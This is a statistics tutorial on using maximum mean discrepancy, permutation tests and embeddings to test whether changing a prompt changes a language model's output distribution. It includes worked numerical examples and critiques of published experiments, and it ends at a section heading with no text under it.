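# Using maximum mean discrepancy to test whether different prompts change a language model's output distribution

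## Asking whether two instructions change what a model writes

A language model picks each piece of text at random, with probabilities that depend on the prompt, so the same prompt can give different answers. Getting a different answer after rewriting a prompt therefore doesn't show that the rewriting caused the difference. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures the overall difference between two sets of answers, one from each prompt. A permutation test then reshuffles the answers between the sets to estimate how often chance alone would produce a difference that large. Arthur Gretton and colleagues published the standard account of the test in 2012, for data of any kind, and researchers have since applied it to text from language models.

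### Advice for a clone

An early experiment in *Silico-centric Theory of Mind* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2024) illustrates the question, although it did not use MMD. GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model, was prompted to help another AI assistant that was about to take the Strange Stories test. The test has sixteen short stories, each ending in a question, such as why a character told a lie. One prompt, called the plain prompt here, described the test-taker only as a language-model assistant. The clone prompt added that the assistant had the same architecture, programming and base model as GPT-4-Turbo. Under both prompts, the model was to write a passage of advice if that seemed useful and output an empty string if not.

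Mukherjee and Chang ran each prompt 250 times, every time in a fresh instance. They reasoned that at least the clone prompt should produce empty strings, because a copy of the model already has any knowledge the model could pass on. All 500 replies contained advice. The passages averaged 2,917.94 characters under the plain prompt (standard deviation 419.39) and 3,048.99 under the clone prompt (standard deviation 383.64). A t-test, which divides the difference between two means by the amount that such a difference typically varies by chance, gave t(498) = -3.646, where 498 is the number of texts minus two. If both prompts led to the same average length, a difference at least this large would occur about three times in 10,000. The advice made almost no difference to test-takers' scores, which were 1.962 out of 2 without it, and 1.966 and 1.963 with it.

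### What a comparison of lengths leaves out

So the remark about the clone, or something that came with it, made the passages longer. Length is a poor guide to whether it also changed what they advised. The two sets could have the same average length even if every passage in one told the test-taker to trust what characters say and every passage in the other told it to doubt them. An average also hides spread, since a prompt that yields equal numbers of very short and very long passages can have the same average as one that always yields medium-length ones. In a related case from survey research, *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) reports that a new prompt can bring a model's answers closer to those of individual respondents while the overall distribution of answers fits worse.

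Mukherjee and Chang compared Shannon entropy as well as length. Entropy measures how evenly a text uses its symbols, and the averages were 4.43 and 4.44 (p = 0.0304). But this entropy is computed from symbol frequencies, so scrambling a passage doesn't change it. The result also fails a common correction for testing two features instead of one, which halves the usual significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.025. Each further feature, such as headings, tone or sentence length, would lower the threshold again.

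To compare content, a model read all 250 passages in each set at once and wrote one typical passage to summarize them. The summary of the plain set had seven points, while the summary of the clone set had eight and put more stress on logic and inference. This comparison shows little, because nobody knows how much two summaries of the *same* 250 passages would differ.

A more suggestive result came from using another instance of the model as a referee to pick the more useful passage in each pair. It chose the plain-prompt passage in 163 of 249 pairs. Mukherjee and Chang then fitted a regression of these choices on the differences in length and entropy. The intercept, -0.834, implies that the referee would still choose the plain-prompt passage about 70% of the time if the two passages had equal length and entropy. Some other difference between the passages may explain this preference. The order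 in which the referee received them may also explain it, since the paper doesn't mention shuffling them and a bias towards whichever came first could produce the same count.

### Why two single answers settle nothing

Running each prompt once would not have reliably shown which one produces longer passages. Given the means and standard deviations above, and lengths that roughly follow a bell curve, the clone-prompt passage is longer in about 59% of random pairs and the plain-prompt passage is longer in the other 41%. For *Beyond One Output*, Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026) interviewed thirteen researchers who work with language models. One complained that "a single output from model A could have also come from model B".

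The variation is large in everyday products. Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026), in *Ask Again*, sent 200 prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, fifty times each for two countries. Two answers from one product to the same prompt named different first items 32% of the time. Averages over many questions also vary. *Scientific Agents* (2026) measured how a system prompt (a standing instruction a developer places before the user's question) affected a model's accuracy on 280 exam questions. Three runs of the same comparison gave gains of 1.8, 0.0 and 0.4 percentage points.

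The experimenter needs a baseline from within one prompt. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) provides one for Qwen-3 8B, a small open model, on the question set TruthfulQA. Two answers to different wordings of a question disagreed in correctness 17.2% of the time, compared with 6.6% for two answers to the same wording. Without this baseline, a reader would attribute the whole 17.2% to the change in wording.

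### Distributions and tests

A prompt's output distribution is the set of probabilities that a model, at fixed settings, will produce each possible text in reply. There are far too many possible texts to list them all, but each answer is one sample from the distribution. Asking whether two instructions change what a model writes means asking whether their output distributions differ.

The sampling temperature affects how much a model's answers vary. At each step, the model scores every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. The software divides these scores by the temperature before converting them into probabilities (*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, 2025). A low temperature favours the likeliest tokens, while a high one gives unlikely tokens more of a chance. At temperature 0, the model should always pick the top-scoring token, so its answers should repeat exactly. They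 often do not, because the scores shift slightly depending on the machine and the other requests that the provider processes in the same batch. When identical prompts were repeated at temperature 0, *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) found that the share of distinct outputs was roughly 24% for gpt-4o-mini and 9% for llama3.1-8b. Comparing two prompts at temperature 0 therefore still requires a test.

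A two-sample test checks whether two sets of observations come from the same distribution. The null hypothesis is that they do, which here means that both prompts give the same output distribution. The experimenter computes a statistic from the data and uses it to find the p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. People often misread the p-value as the probability that the null hypothesis is true. The test rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value falls below a level the experimenter chose beforehand, often 0.05.

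That level controls the false positive rate, which is how often a test rejects a true null hypothesis. *Beyond Pairwise Comparisons* (2026), a paper on intellectual property law, likens the choice of level to a legal standard of proof. Power is how often the test rejects when a particular difference exists, and it depends on the difference and on the number of texts. Ten answers per prompt may be enough to detect a switch from English to French but too few to detect a slight change of tone. A high p-value may therefore mean only that the sample was too small.

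### From texts to similarities

A t-test on lengths reduces each text to one number. An embedding keeps much more information by representing the text as a list of numbers, often hundreds or thousands. A trained model produces these lists so that texts with similar meanings are close together when each list is treated as a point in space.

A kernel is a function that scores how similar two items are. Every kernel corresponds to a list of features, and the score comes from multiplying the matching features of the two items and adding up the products. MMD is the distance between the average features of two distributions. It can be computed from the similarity scores alone, without writing out the features. If both prompts give the same output distribution, answers to different prompts are, on average, as similar as answers to the same prompt.

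Mukherjee (2024), in *Psittacines of Innovation?*, used MMD to compare the outputs of two prompts with opposite aims. GPT-4-Turbo produced 100 humorous brand names, such as Bread Pitt and Tequila Mockingbird, and 100 solemn ones, such as Eternal Oak and Guardian Gate. Mukherjee embedded the names with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and computed the MMD statistic for samples of various sizes. At each size, he compared the statistic with a 99% interval of the values expected if both samples came from the same distribution. He concluded that any ten names were enough to show whether the distributions were the same.

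The result comes from comparing punning names with funeral home names, which most readers could tell apart by eye. Mukherjee doesn't report how often the test rejects over repeated draws of ten, so its power at that sample size is unknown. He also doesn't report a negative control, such as a comparison of two sets of humorous names from the same source, where a sound test should rarely find a difference. The passages from the clone experiment overlap heavily in length and share most of their advice, so the test would probably need far more than ten per sample to distinguish them.

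Mukherjee uses a second-order polynomial kernel, so the MMD depends only on averages of products of two embedding coordinates. If two distributions agree on all those averages, their MMD is zero even if they differ in other ways. Mukherjee therefore claims too much in calling the kernel characteristic, which would mean that the MMD is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

### What has to stay fixed

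A rejection is evidence that two sets of texts come from different distributions. To attribute the difference to the instruction, the experimenter must ensure that nothing else differed.

The easiest mistake is to collect the two sets of answers from different model versions. OpenAI offers models under dated names, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, and under names that it reassigns from one model to the next. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company changed the model behind chat-latest on June 24, 2026. If someone used that name to collect answers to one prompt on June 23 and to the other on June 25, they compared two models as well as two prompts. Dated names avoid this problem, but OpenAI retires old models, so it may be impossible to repeat the test later. Alternating the two prompts from one request to the next also protects against unrecorded changes.

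Both sets of answers have to be sampled at the same temperature, since a higher temperature makes answers more varied even when the prompt is the same. Mukherjee and Chang left it at 1. Temperature can't be changed on some newer models. GPT-5 has no temperature setting for users, according to *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025), and Claude Sonnet 5 returns an error for any value but the default, according to an Anthropic notice reproduced in TMS Software's *Add support to Claude sonnet-5 model*. Experimenters should also check that the provider applies the settings they request. In *Scientific Agents*, a provider kept returning reasoning tokens, the model's intermediate working, after a request for minimal reasoning.

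The length limit matters because it can itself create a difference between the outputs if it cuts off many answers to one prompt and few to the other. Even without a limit, length can dominate an embedding. *GEMCo* (2026), a study of counselling conversations, split real messages at their median length, and the two halves scored 0.060 on MAUVE, another embedding-based measure, where 1 means indistinguishable. An MMD test on the clone passages might therefore mostly detect the 131 extra characters. Trimming all answers to one length doesn't fully solve the problem, because other features tend to change along with length. In *How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context* (2026), a system prompt with a persona and directives added an average of 83.8 tokens and 2.24 headings to each answer, and 12.6 words to each numbered step.

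The test must also use the same user questions with both prompts, and the result holds only for those questions. *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?* (2026) estimates that the choice of system prompt explains 42.9% of the variation in output similarity on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 1.7% on MMLU, where many questions have one standard answer.

Each answer should come from a fresh conversation, because the usual tests assume independent draws. The main part of Mukherjee's study compared AI-written titles for crowdfunding projects with real ones. He fed the earlier AI-written titles back to the model and asked for twenty different ones, so each new batch depended on the batches before it.

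The prompts should differ only in the words under study. Mukherjee and Chang describe theirs as otherwise identical, but the plain prompt has "additional instructions" where the clone prompt has "instructions", and the clone prompt is longer by a phrase and a sentence. Either difference could lengthen the advice even if the idea of a clone had no effect. A third prompt, with an irrelevant remark of equal length, would have helped distinguish these explanations.

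## Computing the statistic and its p-value on a small example

Once an experimenter has two comparable sets of answers, the rest of the test is arithmetic, which can be done on a pocket calculator when there are only four texts per prompt.

### From average features to average similarities

Write φ(x) for the list of features that a kernel assigns to text x, and a dot for the sum of products that gives the similarity score, so that k(x, y) = φ(x)·φ(y). Averaging φ over every text that prompt A can produce, with each text weighted by its probability, gives a list of mean features, a. Prompt B has its own list, b. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, show that the squared MMD is the squared distance between these lists, which expands just as it would for ordinary numbers:

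MMD² = ‖a − b‖² = a·a + b·b − 2a·b

Each product on the right is an average similarity. If x and x′ are independent answers to prompt A, and y and y′ are independent answers to prompt B, then

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

where E means the average over all possible answers. The squared MMD is therefore the average similarity within A, plus the average similarity within B, minus twice the average similarity across the two. The most popular kernel, the Gaussian, has infinitely many features, so software uses this second form.

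Both formulas give the same result in an example with only two possible answers. Suppose a model replies "yes" 70% of the time under prompt A and 50% of the time under prompt B, and otherwise replies "no". Let the features of "yes" be (1, 0) and those of "no" be (0, 1), so that two answers have similarity 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The mean features are (0.7, 0.3) and (0.5, 0.5), and the squared distance between them is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. To use the similarity formula, note that two answers to prompt A match with probability 0.58, two answers to prompt B match with probability 0.50, and an answer to A matches an answer to B with probability 0.50. This gives 0.58 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.08.

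The name "maximum mean discrepancy" comes from an equivalent definition. A function that scores texts has an average score under each prompt. The MMD is the largest gap between these two averages over all functions that the kernel's features can express and whose size is at most 1. Gretton and colleagues call the function with the largest gap the witness function. Apart from a scaling factor, its value at a text is the text's average similarity to A minus its average similarity to B, so it shows which texts are most typical of one prompt and least typical of the other.

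### Why a text should not be compared with itself

The experimenter can't average over all possible answers, so they average over the samples. The obvious method uses every pair in the sample, including each text paired with itself. This gives the biased estimate, which is exactly the squared distance between the average features of the two samples. The self-comparisons make this estimate too high on average.

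The definition uses the similarity of two independent answers to the same prompt, which excludes comparing a text with itself. Under a Gaussian kernel, a text's similarity to itself is always 1, the highest possible score. In a sample of n texts, n of the n² ordered pairs are self-comparisons. Including them raises the average similarity within that sample by 1/n times the gap between 1 and the average similarity of two different texts. The average across the samples contains no self-comparisons to offset this increase, so two samples from the same prompt would appear to differ.

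The unbiased estimate leaves out comparisons of an answer with itself and divides the remaining sum within each sample by n(n − 1) instead of n². Every term then compares two independent answers, so each average has the correct expected value, and so does the total.

Schrab (2025), in *A Practical Introduction to Kernel Discrepancies*, gives both estimates but attributes the bias to comparisons between texts at the same position in A and B, such as the first in each. Those texts are independent, so comparing them causes no bias. Gretton and colleagues describe a second unbiased estimate, for samples of equal size, that omits these comparisons for convenience, but its value depends on the arbitrary order in which the experimenter lists the language model's answers.

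### Four texts per prompt

Suppose an embedding gives each text a single number, such as its position on a scale of formality. Prompt A produces texts at 0, 1, 1 and 2, and prompt B produces texts at 3, 4, 4 and 5. The Gaussian kernel turns the distance d between two texts into a similarity:

k = exp(−d² / 2σ²)

The bandwidth σ controls how quickly similarity falls with distance. Gretton and colleagues set it to the median distance between points in the pooled sample. The eight texts here form 28 pairs with a median distance of 2, so σ = 2 and k = exp(−d²/8).

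| Distance | Similarity | Pairs within A | Pairs within B | Pairs across |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.882 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.607 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.325 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 4 | 0.135 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 5 | 0.044 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The average similarity is 0.856 for the six pairs within A, 0.856 for the six pairs within B, and 0.365 for the sixteen pairs between A and B. The unbiased estimate is 0.856 + 0.856 − 2 × 0.365 = 0.982. Including each text's similarity to itself raises both within-sample averages to 0.892 and gives a biased estimate of 1.054. The order-dependent estimate is 0.955 with the texts in the order given above and 1.001 with B's list reversed.

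The witness function is 0.683 at 0, 0.593 at 1 and 0.238 at 2, so the text at 0 is the most distinctive of prompt A. The function is zero at 2.5, halfway between the samples.

### What the bandwidth does

The Gaussian kernel is characteristic, so the true MMD is zero only if the two distributions of embeddings are identical. (Two prompts could still produce different texts with the same embeddings.) With a limited sample, however, the bandwidth strongly affects which differences the test can find.

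With a very small σ, a text resembles only itself and its exact duplicates, so the test measures little more than how often answers repeat. With a very large σ, all texts look almost equally similar, and the squared MMD approaches the squared distance between the average embeddings, divided by σ². A prompt that made answers more varied without moving their average would then barely change the statistic. Raising σ to 20 in the example also cuts the unbiased estimate from 0.982 to 0.021, but the smaller number does not in itself weaken the test, because regrouping the texts then gives small numbers as well. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2020) note in *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests* that multiplying a kernel by a constant does not change the test.

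The median distance is a compromise between these extremes, and Gretton and colleagues call it a heuristic. It can be a poor choice if the answers to different prompts differ mainly in details much smaller than the typical distance between answers. Reports of a bandwidth should include the kernel formula, because definitions vary. Schrab writes the Gaussian kernel without the 2 in the denominator, and with σ = 2 that version gives an unbiased estimate of 1.125 for the same eight texts.

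### When the estimate is negative

Now let both samples consist of texts at 0, 1, 3 and 4, again with σ = 2. The samples have the same average features, so the biased estimate is 0. The unbiased estimate is −0.237, even though the squared distance it estimates can't be negative.

The statistic is negative because every text in A has an identical copy in B. The average similarity between the samples includes four comparisons of identical texts, each with similarity 1, and is 0.645. The average within each sample leaves out comparisons of a text with itself and is only 0.526. Two independent samples from one prompt would rarely match this perfectly, so in a sense these samples are more alike than chance would make them.

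The estimate of squared MMD can be negative because it is unbiased. If the true value is zero, the estimates must average to zero, so some will be negative if others are positive. Replacing negative estimates with zero would reintroduce an upward bias, which would remain in an average over many questions. A negative estimate also doesn't prove that the prompts are equivalent, since a sample of four texts per prompt could easily miss a moderate difference.

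### The permutation test

Whether 0.982 is large depends on what chance would produce. If both prompts give the same output distribution and all the answers are independent, the labels A and B carry no information. Any other way of dividing the eight texts into two groups of four was just as likely to come up. (If the experiment covers several questions, this holds only for answers to the same question, so the shuffling has to stay within each question.) The test uses this fact as follows:

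1. Compute the similarity of every pair of texts in the pooled sample, and the statistic for the actual grouping.
2. Shuffle the pooled texts, label the first four A and the rest B, and compute the statistic again from the same similarities.
3. Repeat the shuffle R times and count the number of times, b, that the statistic is at least as large as the actual one.
4. Report p = (b + 1)/(R + 1), and reject the null hypothesis if p is no greater than the level chosen beforehand.

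The eight texts can be divided between the two groups of four in only 70 ways, so the example can use every grouping instead of random shuffles. The unbiased estimate averages exactly zero over all 70. Swapping the names of the two groups leaves the statistic at its observed value of 0.982. The next highest value is 0.496, which comes from exchanging the texts at 2 and 3 to give the groups 0, 1, 1, 3 and 2, 4, 4, 5. Only the original grouping and its name-swapped version reach 0.982, so p = 2/70, or about 0.029. For the identical samples in the previous example, all 70 groupings give at least the observed −0.237, so p = 1.

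The "+1" in step 4 counts the actual grouping as one of the possible groupings. Many programs leave it out and report b/R, which can be zero. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, show that this produces too many false positives. With 20 shuffles and a level of 0.05, the false positive rate is 2/21, or about 9.5%. The error becomes serious when someone runs many tests. If a geneticist tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each, about 30 will have a p-value of exactly zero even if no gene differs between the groups, and no correction for multiple testing can remove them. The same would happen in a screen of thousands of pairs of prompts.

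Hemerik and Goeman (2014), in *Exact testing with random permutations*, prove that with the actual grouping included, the false positive rate never exceeds the chosen level, however few the shuffles. Their proof relies on the fact that shuffling an already shuffled sample gives another member of the full set of permutations, so the set is the same whichever order one starts from. Some researchers have broken this condition by allowing only balanced shuffles, in which each new group takes half its texts from A and half from B. This leaves out the groupings most like the actual one, so the actual statistic looks more unusual than it is.

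The choice of bandwidth can also invalidate the test. The median distance is safe because it is computed from the pooled texts, so shuffling the labels doesn't change it. Schrab (2025), in *A Unified View of Optimal Kernel Hypothesis Testing*, stresses that the kernel must be chosen either before seeing the data or without using the labels. An experimenter who tried ten bandwidths, kept the one with the largest statistic and then shuffled with only that bandwidth would reject the null hypothesis too often. They could fix this by repeating the whole search after every shuffle, or by choosing the bandwidth on one part of the data and testing on the rest, as Liu and colleagues do.

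Researchers usually use between 100 and 1,000 shuffles, according to *A Permutation-free Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2022). That paper proposes a modified statistic that needs no shuffles and runs hundreds of times faster, but has somewhat less power. The speedup hardly matters for a few hundred texts. Two sets of 250 passages, as in the clone experiment, form 124,750 pairs. The computer calculates their similarities only once, and each shuffle just adds them up in a different way.

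### The smallest p-value a sample allows

Although the two samples in the example don't overlap at all, p is 0.029, the smallest value possible with four texts per prompt. Swapping the names of two equal-sized groups leaves the statistic unchanged, so at least two of the 70 groupings always tie for the largest value.

| Texts per prompt | Possible groupings | Smallest p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 2/20 = 0.100 |
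| 4 | 70 | 2/70 = 0.029 |
| 5 | 252 | 2/252 = 0.008 |
| 6 | 924 | 2/924 = 0.002 |

With three texts per prompt, the test can never reject at the 0.05 level, even if one prompt produces French and the other English. With equal groups, rejecting at the 0.01 level requires at least five texts per prompt. Swapping two equal groups gives a second split with the same statistic, so at least two splits always count toward the p-value. Unequal groups don't have this duplicate, so four texts from one prompt and five from the other can give a p-value as low as 1/126, the same minimum as five from each.

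Random shuffles can by chance give a smaller p-value than going through every grouping would. In the four-text example, 99 random shuffles miss both of the top groupings about 6% of the time, which gives p = 0.01. The test is still valid because its guarantee allows for the randomness of the shuffles, but another run would probably give a different p-value. With so few texts, it is better to go through every grouping.

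Repeated answers raise the smallest p-value the test can produce. Suppose prompt A gives "yes" three times and "no" once, while prompt B gives "no" four times. Ten of the 70 groupings put all three "yes" answers in the same group, so p = 10/70, or 0.14. The test remains valid but becomes conservative, so it rejects a true null hypothesis less often than the chosen level permits. This matters for short answers and low temperatures, where a model often repeats itself.

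### How the estimate behaves as samples grow

The minimum p-value is only the best result a sample could give. How often the test rejects depends on how much the estimate varies, which differs greatly between a true and a false null hypothesis.

Let D be the true difference between the two lists of mean features. The samples give D plus an error, and with n texts per prompt the error has a typical size proportional to 1/√n, as it does for any average. Squaring the sum gives three terms:

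‖D + error‖² = ‖D‖² + 2D·error + ‖error‖²

If the prompts have the same output distribution, D is zero and only the last term remains. That term is the square of a quantity of order 1/√n, so it is of order 1/n. The unbiased estimate subtracts the term's average, leaving fluctuations of order 1/n around zero. Gretton and colleagues prove that n times the estimate approaches a weighted sum of squared normal variables, shifted to have mean zero. This distribution has a long right tail, unlike a bell curve. The weights depend on the kernel and the output distribution, so no single table of critical values works for every experiment.

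If the prompts differ, the middle term dominates in large samples. The estimate then varies roughly normally around the true squared MMD, with fluctuations of order 1/√n. Quadrupling the number of texts halves these fluctuations, whereas under the null hypothesis it divides them by four. Gretton and colleagues illustrate both cases with 2,000 simulated experiments each. With 50 points per sample from the same normal distribution, the estimates ranged from roughly −0.04 to 0.1. With 100 points per sample from two distributions with very different spreads, they ranged from roughly 0.05 to 0.4.

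Power follows from the two results together. The threshold for rejection is r/n, where r settles down to a constant, so it sinks towards zero while the estimate stays near the true value. Liu and colleagues give the approximate power as

Φ(√n · MMD² / s − r / (√n · s))

where s measures how much the estimate varies when the prompts differ, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Take invented but plausible values of 0.05 for the squared MMD, 0.3 for s and 1.5 for r. The formula gives a power of 43% with 25 texts per prompt, 68% with 50 and 88% with 100. It is a large-sample approximation, so for small samples researchers estimate power by simulation instead, as *Beyond Pairwise Comparisons* does for patent abstracts.

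The smallest distance between mean features that the test can detect shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so detecting half the distance takes about four times as many texts.

The first term in the formula also shows that a kernel giving a larger MMD isn't necessarily better, because s may grow too. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024) ran into this problem in *Detecting Machine-Generated Texts by Multi-Population Aware Optimization for Maximum Mean Discrepancy*. They trained kernels to separate human from machine writing. When the machine texts came from several models, training increased the MMD, but the variance rose sharply and the test's power became unstable.

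Gretton and colleagues also derive thresholds that need neither shuffling nor large samples, but these are high because they must cover the worst case. With a Gaussian kernel, four texts per prompt and a level of 0.05, the square root of the biased estimate would have to reach 2.44. It cannot exceed √2, about 1.41, so the test can never reject. This test needs at least twelve texts per prompt before it can reject, whereas the permutation test can reject with four.

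No method can guarantee high power at a fixed sample size against every possible difference. In an example adapted from an argument by Gretton and colleagues, one system writes a fresh answer each time, while another picks at random from a list of 100 answers that the first system wrote earlier. Their output distributions are clearly different. But ten picks from the list contain no repeats about 63% of the time, and those ten answers are then indistinguishable from ten fresh ones.

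### Energy distance

Some studies of text report an energy distance instead of an MMD. This statistic uses distances between items directly, without converting them into similarities:

energy distance = 2E‖x − y‖ − E‖x − x′‖ − E‖y − y′‖

The statistic estimates twice the average distance between texts from the two distributions, minus the average distance between texts within each distribution. In the four-text example, the average distance is 3 between the samples and 1 within each, excluding comparisons of a text with itself, so the estimate is 2 × 3 − 1 − 1 = 4.

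Sejdinovic, Sriperumbudur and colleagues (2012), in *Equivalence of distance-based and RKHS-based statistics in hypothesis testing*, prove that this is a squared MMD under another name. Choose any fixed point z and define the kernel

k(x, y) = ½(‖x − z‖ + ‖y − z‖ − ‖x − y‖)

If we put this kernel into the formula for squared MMD, all the terms that involve z cancel. The average distance from A to z appears once with a plus sign, from the similarity within A, and once with a minus sign, from the similarity between A and B. The same happens for B. This leaves E‖x − y‖ − ½E‖x − x′‖ − ½E‖y − y′‖, which is half the energy distance. The squared MMD in the example is therefore 2. The permutation test works as before and again gives p = 2/70.

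Conversely, every Gaussian MMD is an energy distance in which 2 − 2k(x, y) replaces the ordinary distance between x and y. Choosing between the two statistics therefore means choosing a kernel. The ordinary energy distance needs no bandwidth, and it is zero only for identical distributions, provided that average distances are finite. Sejdinovic and colleagues found that raising the distances to a power q between 0 and 2, other than the usual q = 1, can give a more powerful test. At q = 2, the statistic is twice the squared distance between the average embeddings, so it cannot detect a change in spread.

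## Patent abstracts: embedding texts and counting how many are needed

Each text in the worked example was already a number, but real answers must first be converted to numbers with an embedding. The embedding determines which differences the test can find. *Beyond Pairwise Comparisons* applies the whole procedure to patent abstracts and reports how many were needed to tell one technical field from another. Anirban Mukherjee and Hannah Chang, who wrote the paper, also ran the clone experiment.

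Mukherjee and Chang, writing for lawyers, treat a body of work as a sample from a process that could have produced other works, and they ask whether two processes have the same distribution. A court deciding whether a body of work is distinctive usually compares one work with one earlier work. For Shakespeare, one of their examples, the idea of sampling from a process is a metaphor, because nobody can draw another play from him. It fits a language model much better, because every answer is a draw from the model's output distribution.

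### From abstract to p-value

Mukherjee and Chang drew 1,000 abstracts from each of three sections of the International Patent Classification: human necessities (such as food and agriculture), chemistry and electricity. They deleted header lines that named the section, because the embedding could have separated the sections by those labels alone. Language model answers that quote the prompt pose the same problem.

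GIST-small-Embedding-v0, a small open embedding model, turned each abstract into a vector of 384 numbers, which the software scaled to length 1. The squared distance between two such vectors is 2 − 2c, where c is their cosine similarity, the measure most papers on embeddings report. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

UMAP then reduced the 384 numbers to 64. It lays items out in fewer dimensions so that close neighbours stay close, but it distorts longer distances. Mukherjee and Chang use it because small irrelevant changes to an item can shift a long embedding a lot, and because points in a space of many dimensions are so sparse that the distances between them become less informative. The remaining steps are the same as in the worked example: a Gaussian kernel with the median distance as its bandwidth, the unbiased estimate,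 and 500 shuffles. The test rejects when p is below 0.01.

UMAP needs more items than dimensions, so it can't reduce fourteen abstracts, seven from each field, to 64 numbers each. For a parallel experiment on images, Mukherjee and Chang processed the whole test set before drawing small samples from it. If they did the same with the patents, the results for seven abstracts also depend on the hundreds of others that UMAP used to compute the layout. Someone with only seven answers per prompt couldn't do this and would have to leave out UMAP.

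### An embedding that loses nothing

An embedding is injective if it never gives two different texts the same list of numbers. Their first proposition states that applying a characteristic kernel to the output of an injective embedding gives a characteristic kernel on the texts themselves. The true MMD is then zero only if both prompts have the same output distribution.

To see why, suppose that some set of texts has probability 0.3 under prompt A and 0.2 under prompt B. An injective embedding maps these texts to points that no other text maps to, so that set of points has probability 0.3 under A and 0.2 under B. The two distributions of points therefore differ, and a characteristic kernel gives them a positive MMD. The MMD between the text distributions is the same, because the kernel value for two texts is computed only from their points.

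Mukherjee and Chang defend the condition by counting. An embedding of 1,024 numbers can take more than 10^5000 different values, far more than there will ever be works to embed, so they treat the chance of a collision as negligible. But the count only shows that a model has enough possible embeddings to avoid collisions. Many embedding models cut off long texts, so two answers that differ only after the cutoff get identical embeddings and the condition fails. *Focus On Facts* (Adeola, 2026) used a model that stops at 1,024 tokens, and 16.8% of the longest kind of text in that study exceeded the limit.

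### What real embeddings keep

Near-collisions are a more common problem. Adeola built 83,263 sets of three texts, each consisting of an original of about 116 words, a near-copy with one fact changed, and a rewrite that kept all the facts. For example, one original describes charged particles moving outside a magnesium surface, and its near-copy replaces magnesium with beryllium. On 8,327 sets held back for testing, an ordinary embedding model put the near-copy closer to the original than the rewrite 99.58% of the time. The average cosine similarity to the original was 0.992 for the near-copies and 0.827 for the rewrites.

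The rewrites were about five times as long as the originals, which explains part of the gap but not all of it. In the quarter of sets whose rewrites had grown least, the false copies were still ahead by 0.119 on average.

The MMD has the same bias because its Gaussian kernel depends on the distances between embeddings. The two similarities correspond to squared distances from the original of about 0.016 for the false copy and 0.346 for the rewrite. If the bandwidth equals the distance between the original and its rewrite, the kernel similarity to the original is 0.98 for the false copy and 0.61 for the rewrite. A prompt that made a model name the wrong metal would barely change the statistic, far less than a prompt that made it wordier.

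Negation causes a similar problem. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compared the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a close paraphrase and with its negation. The model bge-small gave the paraphrase a similarity of 0.89 and the negation 0.95. Seven of the eight other models also scored the negation as more similar, and one gave a tie. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) reports that two long sentences differing only in the words "very well" had a similarity of 0.96, which rose to 0.98 when one of them was negated.

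These examples make embeddings look worse than they are on average. Cao also ran the comparison on a large set of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. For the pairs rated most alike, the paraphrase was closer to the original sentence than the negation was in 77.25% of cases. For pairs rated roughly alike, the split was nearly even. So adding a "not" changes the embedding, but only about as much as a loose rewording does.

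Whether an embedding preserves tone depends on the model. In Adeola's study, the ordinary model gave versions of the same text in different styles an average similarity of 0.79. Training it to ignore style and attend to facts raised the average to 0.96. Similarities from different models are not strictly comparable, but a test using the retrained model would probably need many more answers to detect a request for a friendlier tone. The training was less successful with facts, and the retrained model still scored the false copy higher about 71% of the time.

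None of this contradicts the proposition. A text and its negation have different embeddings, so the true MMD between a prompt that produces one and a prompt that produces the other is positive. But it may be too small to detect with any number of answers an experimenter can realistically collect. The experimenter can easily check this by splitting the answers to one prompt at random, reversing the stance or altering the facts in one half, and running the test. If the test misses this planted change, its failure to find a difference between the real prompts is only weak evidence that there isn't one.

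### How errors in the kernel carry over

The second proposition bounds the error in the squared MMD when the embeddings are slightly wrong. If the kernel used is within ε of an ideal kernel, which gives every pair of texts its proper similarity, then the squared MMD is off by at most 4ε. This is because its formula contains four average similarities, counting the one across the prompts twice, and each can contribute an error of up to ε. For a Gaussian kernel, an error of at most η in the squared distances changes the similarities by at most η/(2σ²) and the squared MMD by at most 2η/σ².

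Mukherjee and Chang call this a "safety guarantee". If no similarity is off by more than ε = 0.01, the squared MMD is off by at most 0.04. That error hardly matters between patent fields, where the squared MMD is at least 0.37, but it could wipe out the whole difference between two prompts whose squared MMD is 0.03. The guarantee also requires a bound on ε, and nobody has the ideal kernel needed to measure it. If the ideal kernel treated a claim and its denial as very different, an embedding model that scores their similarity at 0.95 would be off by far more than 0.01.

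UMAP can change the result a lot. *Beyond Pairwise Comparisons* compares human paintings with images from Stable Diffusion, an image generator, and gives an average squared MMD of 0.837 in one place and 0.235 in another, with the same ten styles and the same image embedding. It doesn't explain the gap, but UMAP is the most likely cause. *Charting the Parrot’s Song* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2025) didn't use UMAP and got 0.08 to 0.11 for two image generators when it pooled the styles. *Beyond Pairwise Comparisons* gives similar pooled figures for the same two generators, 0.078 and 0.125, which suggests that its smaller numbers come from embeddings without UMAP. Whatever the cause, a squared MMD means little unless the reader knows which embedding, reduction and bandwidth were used.

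### Why a poor embedding doesn't cause false positives

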